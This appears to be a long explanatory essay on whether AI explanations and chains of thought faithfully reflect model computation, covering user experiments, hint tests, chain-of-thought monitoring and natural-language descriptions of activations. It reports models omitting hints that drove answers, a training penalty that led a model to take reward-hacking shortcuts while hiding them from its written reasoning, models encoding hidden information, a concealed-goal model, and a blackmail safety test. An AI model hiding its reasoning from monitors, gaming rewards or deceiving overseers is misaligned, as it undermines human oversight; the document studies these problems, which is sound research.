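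Two larger experiments held the AI's accuracy at 60% by using six puzzles it had solved and four it had got wrong. In the first, 100 students in five groups of 20 worked on visual puzzles. Students without AI got 24.6% right, and the four groups shown the AI's answer got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding an explanation in sentences, a heatmap or the probability the AI gave to each option made no significant difference.

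The second experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. Eighty students, again in groups of 20, saw answers from ChatGPT-5, and three of the four groups saw additional material.

| What students saw besides the answer | Correct answers they followed | Wrong answers they corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
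| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the model's explanations helped people both to accept right answers and to correct wrong ones. Only the group that saw them did better than the model's own 60%. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference between this group and each of the others was highly significant. The students in this group still corrected fewer than half of the wrong answers.

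The form of an explanation can matter a lot even when its content stays the same. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presented the same arguments either as organised text or as a graph, with boxes for the claims and lines showing which ones supported or contradicted each other. The 204 participants got either verbal puzzles, such as working out from a timetable when someone could have gone to the park, or visual puzzles like those above. Each person solved 15 puzzles, answering each one before and after reading the argument. Five of the arguments led to a wrong answer. The table compares the results for graphs and text.

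| Effect of using a graph instead of text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers people corrected | 12.7 percentage points more | 23.3 percentage points fewer |
| Satisfaction rating | 0.76 lower | 0.74 higher |
| Reported effort | 0.53 higher | 0.94 higher |

For both kinds of puzzle, people were more satisfied with the format that led to worse decisions, so a company that chose a format by surveying users' satisfaction would have picked the worse one each time.

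The explanations people prefer don't always give them the best understanding. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study of recommender systems in which people found graphs more usable than lists of important features, though text sometimes gave them a better understanding. Understanding a model doesn't guarantee good decisions either. In the experiments on apartment prices, the people who were best at predicting the model's output were worse at correcting its biggest mistake.

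### Whether people can check the answer

One likely reason for these mixed results is that people can check some answers and not others. The right answer to an LSAT question follows from a text the student can read. If the explanation is that the author assumes something, the student can look for that assumption in the text, and may notice a better answer if it isn't there.

The facts on a form don't determine a person's income or exam results. Suppose GPT-4o predicts that a student will pass because he has never failed a class, is rarely absent and studies at least five hours a week. If he fails, every sentence of the explanation may still have been true and sensible, so even careful reading wouldn't have revealed the error. Explanations like this give people a reason to follow the model but don't help them catch its mistakes.

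The used-car case is somewhere in between, because a buyer can check whether the paint is scratched but can't determine from that alone whether the price is too high. Mishra and colleagues similarly note that their explanations described how the system reached its advice but gave people no additional evidence about the car.

This is also part of why visual puzzles are harder to explain. They have a definite answer, but a reader has to translate "the shapes rotate in each row" back into the picture and remember it while checking the next claim. With an abstract graph, the reader has to translate that too. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, people with visual puzzles asked for marks on the pictures. For the verbal puzzles, the graph already showed which step depended on which, so a reader could find the faulty one. Half of the 60 arguments for wrong answers that the researchers examined contained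 a wrong conclusion drawn from valid evidence.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the experiments with visual puzzles and LSAT questions also used different AI models. Cohen and colleagues sometimes had to tell Claude 3.7 Sonnet how many shapes a picture contained because it couldn't count them reliably. Better visual explanations from a newer model might have helped more. Separating the effect of the task from that of the model would require a single model that explains the visual puzzles and the LSAT questions equally well.

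When people need to check an AI's answer, evidence may be more useful to them than a longer explanation. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren and colleagues (2026) let non-experts inspect the sources behind an AI's verdicts on factual claims. People relied on this evidence throughout the experiment. They looked at it less often when they also had an explanation in ordinary sentences, but went back to it when the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient. That works well if people can recognise a flawed explanation, but a fluent one with a hidden mistake could stop them from looking at the evidence that would expose it.

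People's prior knowledge also affects whether they accept an AI's advice. When GPT-5.1 was wrong about a car, participants who knew more about cars were more likely to reject its advice. In the staged puzzle experiment, when students' first answer differed from the AI's, those least confident in their own answer switched to the AI's 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the most confident. But confidence isn't the same as knowledge, and a confident student may reject good advice.

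Beginners have the most to learn from an explanation but are the least able to tell whether it is right. For example, the contrastive explanations about exercise taught people to make better choices later but didn't stop them from following wrong suggestions.

Willingness to think hard may also help, but only to a limited extent. With graphs, the tendency to follow wrong answers fell more among people who said they enjoyed thinking, and these people also rejected more of the right answers. A format that makes people more critical doesn't necessarily make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

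### What the experiments leave out

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) argues that researchers should assess whether an explanation is plausible, useful and faithful. Most of the experiments on decisions didn't test faithfulness.

In some cases the explanations could hardly have been faithful. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a puzzle and an answer, sometimes a wrong one, and had it write an argument for that answer. Even a good argument couldn't describe how the model had found the answer, because the model had been given it. Marusich and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a prediction and then an explanation, and didn't check whether the explanation matched the computation behind the prediction.

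Martens and colleagues came closer, because SHAP computes its scores from the model. But they compared a story about the scores with a chart of the same scores, and neither describes the model's steps between input and output.

These experiments therefore mostly test whether an argument helps people judge an answer. That may be all a student needs for a single LSAT question, but it isn't enough for a bank deciding whether to let a model handle its next thousand applications, because a good argument for one decision doesn't show how the model will make the others.

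A more direct experiment could use a model that researchers already understand, such as the small loan model, which counts only the years in an applicant's current job. One explanation would state this rule, and another would say, plausibly but falsely, that the model counts all years of work. Each would come in two forms, as ordinary sentences and as a diagram of the calculation. Another group would get an empty explanation, as Eiband and colleagues recommend, so that researchers could separate the effect of the content from the effect of getting any explanation.

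Participants would rate the explanation, predict the model's decisions about new applicants, and then choose which of its decisions to overrule. Some applicants would need to have changed jobs recently, because the true and false explanations predict the same decisions for anyone who has had only one employer.

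## Whether a model's written reasoning describes its computation

In the puzzle experiments, the explanations came after the answers. Many language models also write a chain of thought, intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer. It is usually in ordinary sentences, so it has human form without translation. That makes it a good test of whether an explanation in human form is also true.

Suppose a user asks for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. A model typically writes that it needs the third side, adds 25 and 144 to get 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds the three sides to get 30. Unlike Claude's account of carrying the 1, this text can affect the answer, because a language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and everything it has written so far is part of the input for the next one. When it writes "30", its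 input includes the 13. But it might also have recognised the triangle from its training and written out the steps anyway, and the text would look the same.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Fazl Barez and colleagues, describes what makes a chain of thought a faithful explanation. Its steps must affect the answer, so that replacing one with its opposite would change the result. The answer must depend on the reasoning rather than on something else, such as a solution the model saw in the prompt. The text must also include every critical cause, though it needn't record every internal computation. Ideally the reasoning would also be sound, but this isn't required, because an explanation can faithfully describe bad reasoning.

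### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced a way to detect when a chain of thought omits a cause of the model's answer. Researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a cue that points to a different answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the chain of thought mentions the cue.

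For one cue, they ordered the options in a prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. According to Barez and colleagues, the chains of thought contained no mention of the order, only arguments for whatever answer the model had picked. Similarly, the shoppers who chose the stockings on the far right did not mention position when they explained their choice.

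Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to write long chains of thought. Young (2026) summarises the results in *Lie to Me*. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. A model rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

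Young repeated the test on 12 downloadable models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted the rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a user who reads only the answer would miss most of them.

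The measured rate of acknowledging a hint depends on who or what classifies the responses, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 points apart. Responses can be hard to classify, for instance when a model writes "an expert suggests C" and then presents a separate argument for C.

Barez and colleagues also cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. Every explanation leaves things out, and an omission isn't a false statement. But leaving out the hint is hard to excuse when someone wants to know why the model answered C rather than B, because the hint is the difference that, under Lipton's condition, an explanation should cite.

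A model can also invent steps to reach an answer it was given. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced Claude's addition, gave it a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Claude wrote a derivation that used an intermediate value of 0.8 and arrived at 4. The tracing suggested that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing 0.8 because multiplying it by 5 gives 4.

### Which steps change the answer

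The hint test assesses a chain of thought as a whole. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reader can tell from the text which individual steps mattered.

They measured a step's importance by stopping the model just before it and having the model continue from there 50 times. They counted how often it reached the answer it had originally given, then did the same from just after the step. The importance of step *a* is

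*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

where *s* is the question plus the reasoning so far, *V*(*s*) is the probability of reaching the original answer from there, and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is that probability once the model has also written *a*.

Fifty continuations give only a rough estimate of the probability. If the true probability is 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 10 points. Among hundreds of steps, many would look important by chance. Du and colleagues therefore called a step consequential only if they could be at least 95% sure that the probability had moved by more than 10 points at that step and stayed at its new level.

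In one geometry solution, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and decided to check again, which did not change the probability of its final answer. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", found a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%. A careful reader might have guessed that the later check mattered more, because it is more specific, but could not have told from the wording how much each check changed the probability.

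Only about 2% of the steps in maths solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, were consequential. Du and colleagues had four language models read these solutions and rate every step, then scored how well each set of ratings ranked the consequential steps above the others. Random ratings would score about 0.02. Even a perfect judge couldn't score 1, because the labels come from sampled continuations, so the researchers estimated a ceiling by using half of the continuations to predict the labels computed from the other half. The best judge scored between a ninth and a sixth of the ceiling.

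Training the judges for this task helped much more on solutions that ended in a wrong answer than on correct ones. On familiar problem sets, the trained judges reached about half the ceiling for wrong solutions. For correct solutions, they scored at most 0.10 when the ceiling was above 0.5. Wrong solutions may be easier because the decisive step is often the last one, where the model writes down a wrong answer.

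The judges had at most 32 billion parameters, and a stronger model might do better. The researchers didn't test people. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who reads a correct solution to find out what led the model to it.

A step of zero importance may still be needed, though. Du and colleagues found that when the small model wrote longer reasoning, the share of problems it was likely to get right from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. They describe such problems as "effectively solved before the response begins". I think this goes too far, because the continuations also include written reasoning. A pupil who always gets long multiplication right has a 100% chance of success before writing anything, but may be unable to do it without paper. The researchers concede that in logical expressions, too, a step can be necessary and still have zero importance by their measure, which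 identifies only turning points, not every step an answer depends on.

They also applied this measure to responses with and without a hint. The model read 100 accounts of everyday conflicts in which most people thought the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. With a hint that the author was not in the wrong, the model agreed with the hint 95% of the time, and 15% of its responses contained a consequential step. In most of the responses with the hint, the hint had already determined the answer and no written step made much difference to it, even if the text mentioned the hint.

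### When the model needs the text

Barez and colleagues conclude from findings like these that a chain of thought isn't enough to explain a model without further checks. They worry that researchers often assume otherwise. In a sample of 1,000 papers that used chains of thought, 21.7% relied on them as an account of the model's computation, either in their main method or in an argument about safety. Among medical papers, 14 of 35 did. These figures are approximate because GPT-4o classified the papers from excerpts.

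The usual reply is that a model can't easily leave out reasoning that it needs. A language model can do only a limited number of successive steps of computation for each word it writes. If a problem requires more, the model has to write intermediate results in the text, where a reader can find them. *When chain of thought is necessary, language models struggle to evade monitors*, a 2025 paper by Scott Emmons and colleagues, supports this view. The step measurements also fit it, since nearly every solution to the hardest maths problems contained a consequential step, while solutions to easy ones often had none.

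Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that chains of thought be read for signs that a model intends to misbehave, as an imperfect addition to other safety methods. This is more compatible with the position of Barez and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest, because monitoring only requires the text to reveal a bad plan reasonably often. Ana needs more from the bank, because a text that usually reveals bad plans could still give the wrong reason for refusing her loan.

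Even when a model depends on its written reasoning, the text may carry different information for the model than for a human reader. Du and colleagues cite a proposal to treat written reasoning as stored computation for the model's own use more than as a message to a reader. Young cites experiments in which models encoded necessary information in a chain of thought, but not in the ordinary meaning of its words, and human readers couldn't interpret it.

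Models may also rely less on written reasoning as they improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that predict text better before any further training can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, and training on text written by other models can both make a model better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI expects more intelligent systems to be harder to monitor through their chains of thought, though it calls its measurements of unwritten reasoning and of this control imperfect proxies. A developer who finds one model's written reasoning informative would therefore have to test the next model too.

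### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers might try to improve a model's explanations by rewarding the ones that look acceptable. Google did something close to this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a good score without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work.

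According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the same period, so anyone reading the chains of thought would have thought the problem was going away. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

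Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% increase means it took 126 at the end. The penalty would then have increased the number of shortcuts the model didn't mention from about 11 to about 46, while reducing the number it did mention only slightly, from about 89 to about 80.

The model could avoid the penalty by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Giving them up would have lowered its score, while leaving them out of its written reasoning would have had almost no effect on the score.

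In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change. However, this was one small run with a model that Google didn't release, so the effects may differ in size in other models. Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

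The same thing could happen with any reward that depends only on how an explanation reads. If a bank trained a model on customers' ratings of its explanations, the model could learn to mention debt, which customers accept as a reason, while still basing its decisions on their postcodes. To avoid this, the reward has to depend on whether the explanation is true.

### Training text and internals to agree

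In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to build such a reward. On three tasks, they compared what a model wrote with what classifiers detected in its activations, using three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters.

| Task | What the text claims | What the classifier looks for | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine two facts | The model went through a particular linking fact | The linking fact | 0.45–0.51 |
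| Questions with a misleading hint | The model relied on the hint | Influence of the hint | 0.57–0.60 |
| Two-digit multiplication | The model added two partial products | Dependence of the total on the written partial products | 0.59–0.76 |

The score isn't simply the share of cases in which text and internals agree. Let *a* be the share in which both show the strategy, *d* the share in which neither does, and *e* the share in which they disagree. Then

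score = ½ [2*a* / (2*a* + *e*) + 2*d* / (2*d* + *e*)]

which is 1 for perfect agreement. A question in the first task might be who the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse is, and the linking fact is that her spouse is Justin Bieber. On such questions, Google's Gemma 2 had *a* = 16.4%, *d* = 29.3% and *e* = 54.3%, which gives 0.45. In all the disagreements, the model wrote down the linking name but the classifier didn't find it in the activations. Hong and colleagues suspect that the model had jumped straight to the answer. The classifier checks only two points in the text, though, so it could have missed a name that the model retrieved slightly later.

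The multiplication test is more convincing because it changes the text. To multiply 47 by 36, a model might write 282 and 1,410, then add them to get 1,692. The researchers would change the 282 to, say, 287 and let the model continue. If it writes 1,697, it is using the partial products, but if it still writes 1,692, it got the total some other way. They trained the classifier on the results of such changes.

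They then trained the models with one point for a correct answer and one for agreement between text and internals. They tried three training methods, and the best one for each model and task raised the score by 25.5% on average. On questions that combine two facts, the models improved mostly by changing what they wrote, no longer naming links they apparently hadn't used. On multiplication, they changed how they computed instead. Among the cases that improved, altering a partial product changed the output 72% of the time after training, up from 29% before.

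Some of the improvement on hints came from removing false claims of having used them. Before training, Qwen3-8B wrote in 12.7% of its responses that it had relied on the hint, but in about 70% of those responses the classifier found no sign that the hint had influenced the model. The usual hint test would miss these false claims because it includes only responses in which the hint changed the answer.

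Training on multiplication also made the models more accurate. Gemma 2 went from 63% correct to as much as 81%. The human method worked better here than the model's own, although Jin and colleagues warned that making a model reason more like a person could make it less accurate. The human method probably won't work better on tasks that models already do better than people.

Rewarding agreement with a classifier could backfire, as Google's penalty did, if a model learned to produce activations that satisfy the classifier without changing anything else. Hong and colleagues checked for this with tools they hadn't used in training, and most of the gains remained. But each of their tasks had a single known strategy to look for. A bank's model or a medical assistant rarely has one, so someone would have to discover the strategy before rewarding the model for reporting it.

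### Predicting what the model will do

A self-explanation might be useful without matching the internals if it helped people predict the model's behaviour, a property called simulatability. To test this, researchers can show readers a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then change the question and ask them to predict the new answer. Other readers make the same predictions without the explanation, and the difference in accuracy shows how much it helped. In the 2026 paper *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Harry Mayne and colleagues defend self-explanations on the grounds that they help predict model behaviour.

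The choice of new questions strongly affects how well an explanation predicts the model's answers. Claude's account of carrying the 1 predicts its answer to every sum it gets right. But if researchers changed the hint in its trigonometry problem from 4 to 3, a reader who believed Claude's derivation would expect the answer to stay at 4, while a model working backwards from the hint would probably answer 3.

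Language models also make these tests noisy. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and that removing a comma can change an answer. Readers can't predict such changes from any explanation. Researchers could allow for this by running each question several times and including some rewordings that keep its meaning.

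Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a way to train for a related property, which is how much a chain of thought reveals about the output that follows it. They reward the mutual information between the two,

*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*)

where *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the output *Y*, and *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the chain of thought *C*. If half of a model's responses are unsafe, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether the next one will be. A chain of thought that always gives this away removes the whole bit.

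The training needs no human labels and no monitor, so it doesn't directly reward a model for evading a monitor. It made chains of thought more informative in three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one that had learned to hide things from a monitor. In other models, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses. But text can be informative without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg's system, which highlighted random punctuation whenever it was wrong, would also score well on this measure.

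Models' reports about their own state can depend heavily on wording. In Szeider's (2026) *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, tried to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. At each step they rated their state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). One tool was described as relieving "processing strain" but had no effect on the task. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by 1.17 points on average. A tool with a neutral description had much less effect. In two of the four models, the drop persisted even when they were instructed to ignore such language.

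Szeider allows that the wording may have changed some internal state and that the ratings may have tracked that state accurately. Either way, a developer who took a lower rating as a sign of progress would have been wrong, since none of the 200 runs succeeded.

### Arguments instead of explanations

Advait Sarkar argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that users should stop treating a model's accounts of its own answers as explanations. When a user asks a model why it gave an answer, the model runs again and predicts more text. Sarkar claims that the model can't report on the activations behind the original answer because it has no access to them.

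Some information about how a language model reached an answer could be available to it, because it computes each new word in a conversation partly from stored results of its earlier computation. Experiments are needed to test whether it uses that information. Claude's account of the sum suggests that it often doesn't.

Relying on a model to check its own output is risky in practice. Two New York lawyers submitted a legal brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had tried to check by asking ChatGPT, which answered that a case was real and could be found in legal databases.

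Sarkar proposes that when users ask for an explanation, the system should first tell them that it can't explain its own behaviour. It could then offer arguments for and against its answer, clearly labelled as arguments. This is close to calling self-explanations justifications, although Sarkar thinks even "justification" implies too much introspection. Often people need only the argument. Someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula usually wants to know how the formula works, and can test it without knowing how the model came up with it.

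Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. They call these explanations "questionably faithful" but potentially very useful for making decisions. For example, a medical system could list the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor. But they also write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon", which seems to rule out most of the explanations they want to use.

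The two claims are compatible if they apply to different uses of the model's written argument. If the argument played no part in the model's answer, a doctor can still safely act on it after checking it against the patient's notes, but can't use it to predict the model's next diagnosis.

Checking a model's stated reasons also won't reveal whether a hint influenced its answer. Suppose a referral letter says that the family doctor suspects pneumonia, and the model lists several good reasons for diagnosing pneumonia. Every reason may be in the patient's notes, even if the model would have diagnosed something else without the family doctor's opinion. The hospital doctor can test this by deleting that opinion from the letter and running the model again, preferably more than once.

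## Putting internal states into ordinary language

Asking a model for its reasons produces an explanation that resembles human reasoning but may be false. Tracing the model's computation gives better evidence of how it reached its answer, but the resulting diagrams take training to read. Several groups of researchers are trying to make this evidence easier to read by having a language model describe a model's activations in English. The main difficulty is checking whether these descriptions are true.

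### Features and their labels

An older way of attaching words to activations starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to encode each activation and then reconstruct it from the code. Training penalises the network for using many units of the code at once, so it learns to rebuild each activation by adding up a few directions from a long list. These directions are features, like those in the diagrams of Claude's addition.

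Training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, so the features come without names. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how they are labeled. A person or another model looks at the inputs on which a feature is most active and writes down what those inputs have in common. Researchers then test how well this label predicts where the feature will be active in other text.

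A label can pass that test and still be wrong. Suppose a feature responds to formal politeness, but a researcher has seen it only in companies' letters to unhappy customers and labels it "apology". The label will work well for those letters but fail for an informal apology such as "sorry, mate", which won't activate the feature. A label can also be too narrow. Someone who had seen the "6 plus 9" feature only in sums would not have expected it to help predict the year of a volume of *Polymer*.

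Familiar words can also mislead by suggesting that a model's concept is the same as ours. In 2017, OpenAI reported a single unit whose activity correlated with whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) prefer to call the concept *sentiment*ₘ, with M for machine. The new label reminds researchers that the model's concept probably differs from ours in ways nobody has worked out yet.

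### From activation to text and back

A label describes one feature wherever it occurs, while a single activation combines many features. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a method that describes a whole activation in a few short paragraphs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call it a natural language autoencoder because its internal code is ordinary text. It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

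1. The *verbaliser* receives an activation in the place where a word would normally go, and writes a description of it.
2. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and produces an activation.
3. A program measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original, and both copies learn from the error.

If *h* is the original activation, *z* the description and *R*(*z*) the rebuilt activation, the loss is

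*L* = E ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

where E means the average over many activations and descriptions. The reconstructor learns directly to reduce this error. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, so descriptions that lead to smaller errors become more likely.

The researchers report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − *L* / E ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h̄* is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.4 and the reconstructor's error is 0.08, the FVE is 0.8. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect.

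Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the verbaliser has no correct examples to learn from. Instead, Claude Opus 4.5 read pieces of text and wrote what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. Training both copies of the model on these guesses gave a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.3–0.4. Further training to reduce the reconstruction error raised it to 0.6–0.8.

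The descriptions read like human writing because of that first stage and a penalty for drifting from its style. The loss itself doesn't require readable text. In early runs without the first stage, some verbalisers ended up writing gibberish even though the reconstruction kept improving.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Lindsey and colleagues had already found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the next line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their method to the newer Claude Opus 4.6 at the line break, and the resulting description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

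They then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two rebuilt activations, and added a scaled version of it to Claude's real activation. This worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some of the other results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

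This is evidence that the description captured something Claude was using. But the new description contained the word "mouse", so the edit may only have made Claude more likely to write that word. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and adjusted the activation as before, Claude gave odd numbers much more often. The edit seems to have changed something that Claude's choice depended on. However, the original tendency to give even numbers was fragile and didn't appear when the researchers tried the same prompt through Claude's public interface.

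The method has also helped researchers find problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Russian kept appearing in descriptions of its activations long before the reply began, so the researchers suspected its training data. They found examples that paired a question translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports a test on the version of Claude with a concealed goal. An automated investigator with access to the descriptions, but not to the training data, discovered the goal in 12–15% of attempts. With other tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time.

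### Informative and mostly false

The descriptions contain many invented claims. One for the rhyme falsely claimed that the text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. The researchers recommend reading for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method.

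With more training, reconstruction improved but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. The writing got steadily worse because nothing in the training rewarded good writing.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. They counted false claims by having a language model split each description into separate claims and compare these with the source text. In four systems that Anthropic had released for open models, the source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims.

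According to one source text, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description got the subject right but incorrectly gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

Yet the descriptions were informative enough that a language model that read only the description could pick the real continuation of the text from ten options more than 96% of the time.

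### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld explain how a description can be informative and false. The reconstructor uses the description to identify which activation to rebuild, and this can work even if parts of it are false.

A description of an activation might include two claims, that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to rebuild the activation. If someone replaced the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation. Whether the claim is true has no separate effect, so a description can be good enough to rebuild the activation and still be wrong about what the model is doing.

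Šekrst and Geld also argue that checking a description by another method is hardest where it matters most. In one safety test, Claude could have blackmailed an engineer who was planning to replace it, but did not. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody can directly check whether Claude believed this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the idea indirectly by making the prompts in several such tests more realistic, and signs of suspicion became less common or stayed the same. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation that only tracked how artificial the prompts looked would have changed in the same way.

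I think they are right about the reconstruction score. Their objection is weaker against experiments like the one with the mouse, which test how the model behaves after an edit. They accept this, and suggest making such edits routine. A program would change the claim about what an activation does, for example from "softening bad news" to "being blunt". If the rebuilt activation stayed the same, the program would mark the claim as unverified. If it changed, the program would apply that change to the model and check whether its behaviour changed as the claim predicted, in this case whether the reply became blunter.

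This applies Woodward's test to a sentence. But one failed edit wouldn't refute a claim, since even the edit from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time. Šekrst and Geld also want every description to separate claims about what an activation does from the details that identify it. They would report how often the checkable claims are false and use that rate as a minimum estimate for the claims nobody can check.

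### A true account against false ones

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used one of the released systems to measure the difference between identifying and describing. In each comparison, the reconstructor turned two descriptions into activations, and the description that produced the activation closer to the real one was scored as better.

The first set of comparisons was between the verbaliser's description of an activation and descriptions of activations from other conversations. For each of 40 conversations, the right description was compared with eight others, and it won all 320 comparisons.

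For the second set, another language model wrote fluent copies of the correct description that contained one, two or four false claims. One copy differed only in replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original beat these copies only 56–64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With a single false claim, the figure was 60.2% (95% confidence interval 47% to 73%).

The false claims had little effect on the reconstructor. A single false claim increased its error, measured as an angle between activations, by an average of 0.06 degrees, compared with 24 degrees for a description of a different activation. Lightly rewording the original description without changing its meaning increased the error by 1.78 degrees, more than a false claim did.

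This result may be less damaging than it looks, because the experiment assumed that the original descriptions were true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims made by what appears to be the same system were unsupported or contradicted. If the original detail was invented, we shouldn't expect the reconstructor to favor it over a different invention. Some of the near-chance results may therefore come from comparing one false account with another. A fairer test would start with descriptions that someone had checked against the conversation.

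*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) provides better evidence that the reconstructor relies on the gist. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims one at a time and found that only about 2% of the changes noticeably harmed the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because a similar test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But paraphrasing did little harm to the reconstruction, while masking the content words ruined it.

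A reconstructor could also learn to rely on false wording. In an artificial setting where Dingeto knew exactly what the texts contained, all five ordinary training runs developed private codes, in which a word like "mirror" might stand for something unrelated to mirrors. A reconstructor trained separately couldn't use these codes. The released systems show little sign of them so far, and still work well when an outside model rewrites the descriptions.

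Both experiments tested claims about the text, which a reader could check without these methods. Results may be better or worse for claims about what a model plans or intends.

### Attempts at repair

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reward. The reconstructor must make a single guess, so a description that narrows the possibilities doesn't increase the reward unless it also shifts their average. For example, if an activation has length 1 and is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, a guess of north has a squared error of 0, 4, 2 or 2, respectively, which averages 2. If a description correctly rules out east and west, the possible errors are 0 and 4, which still average 2.

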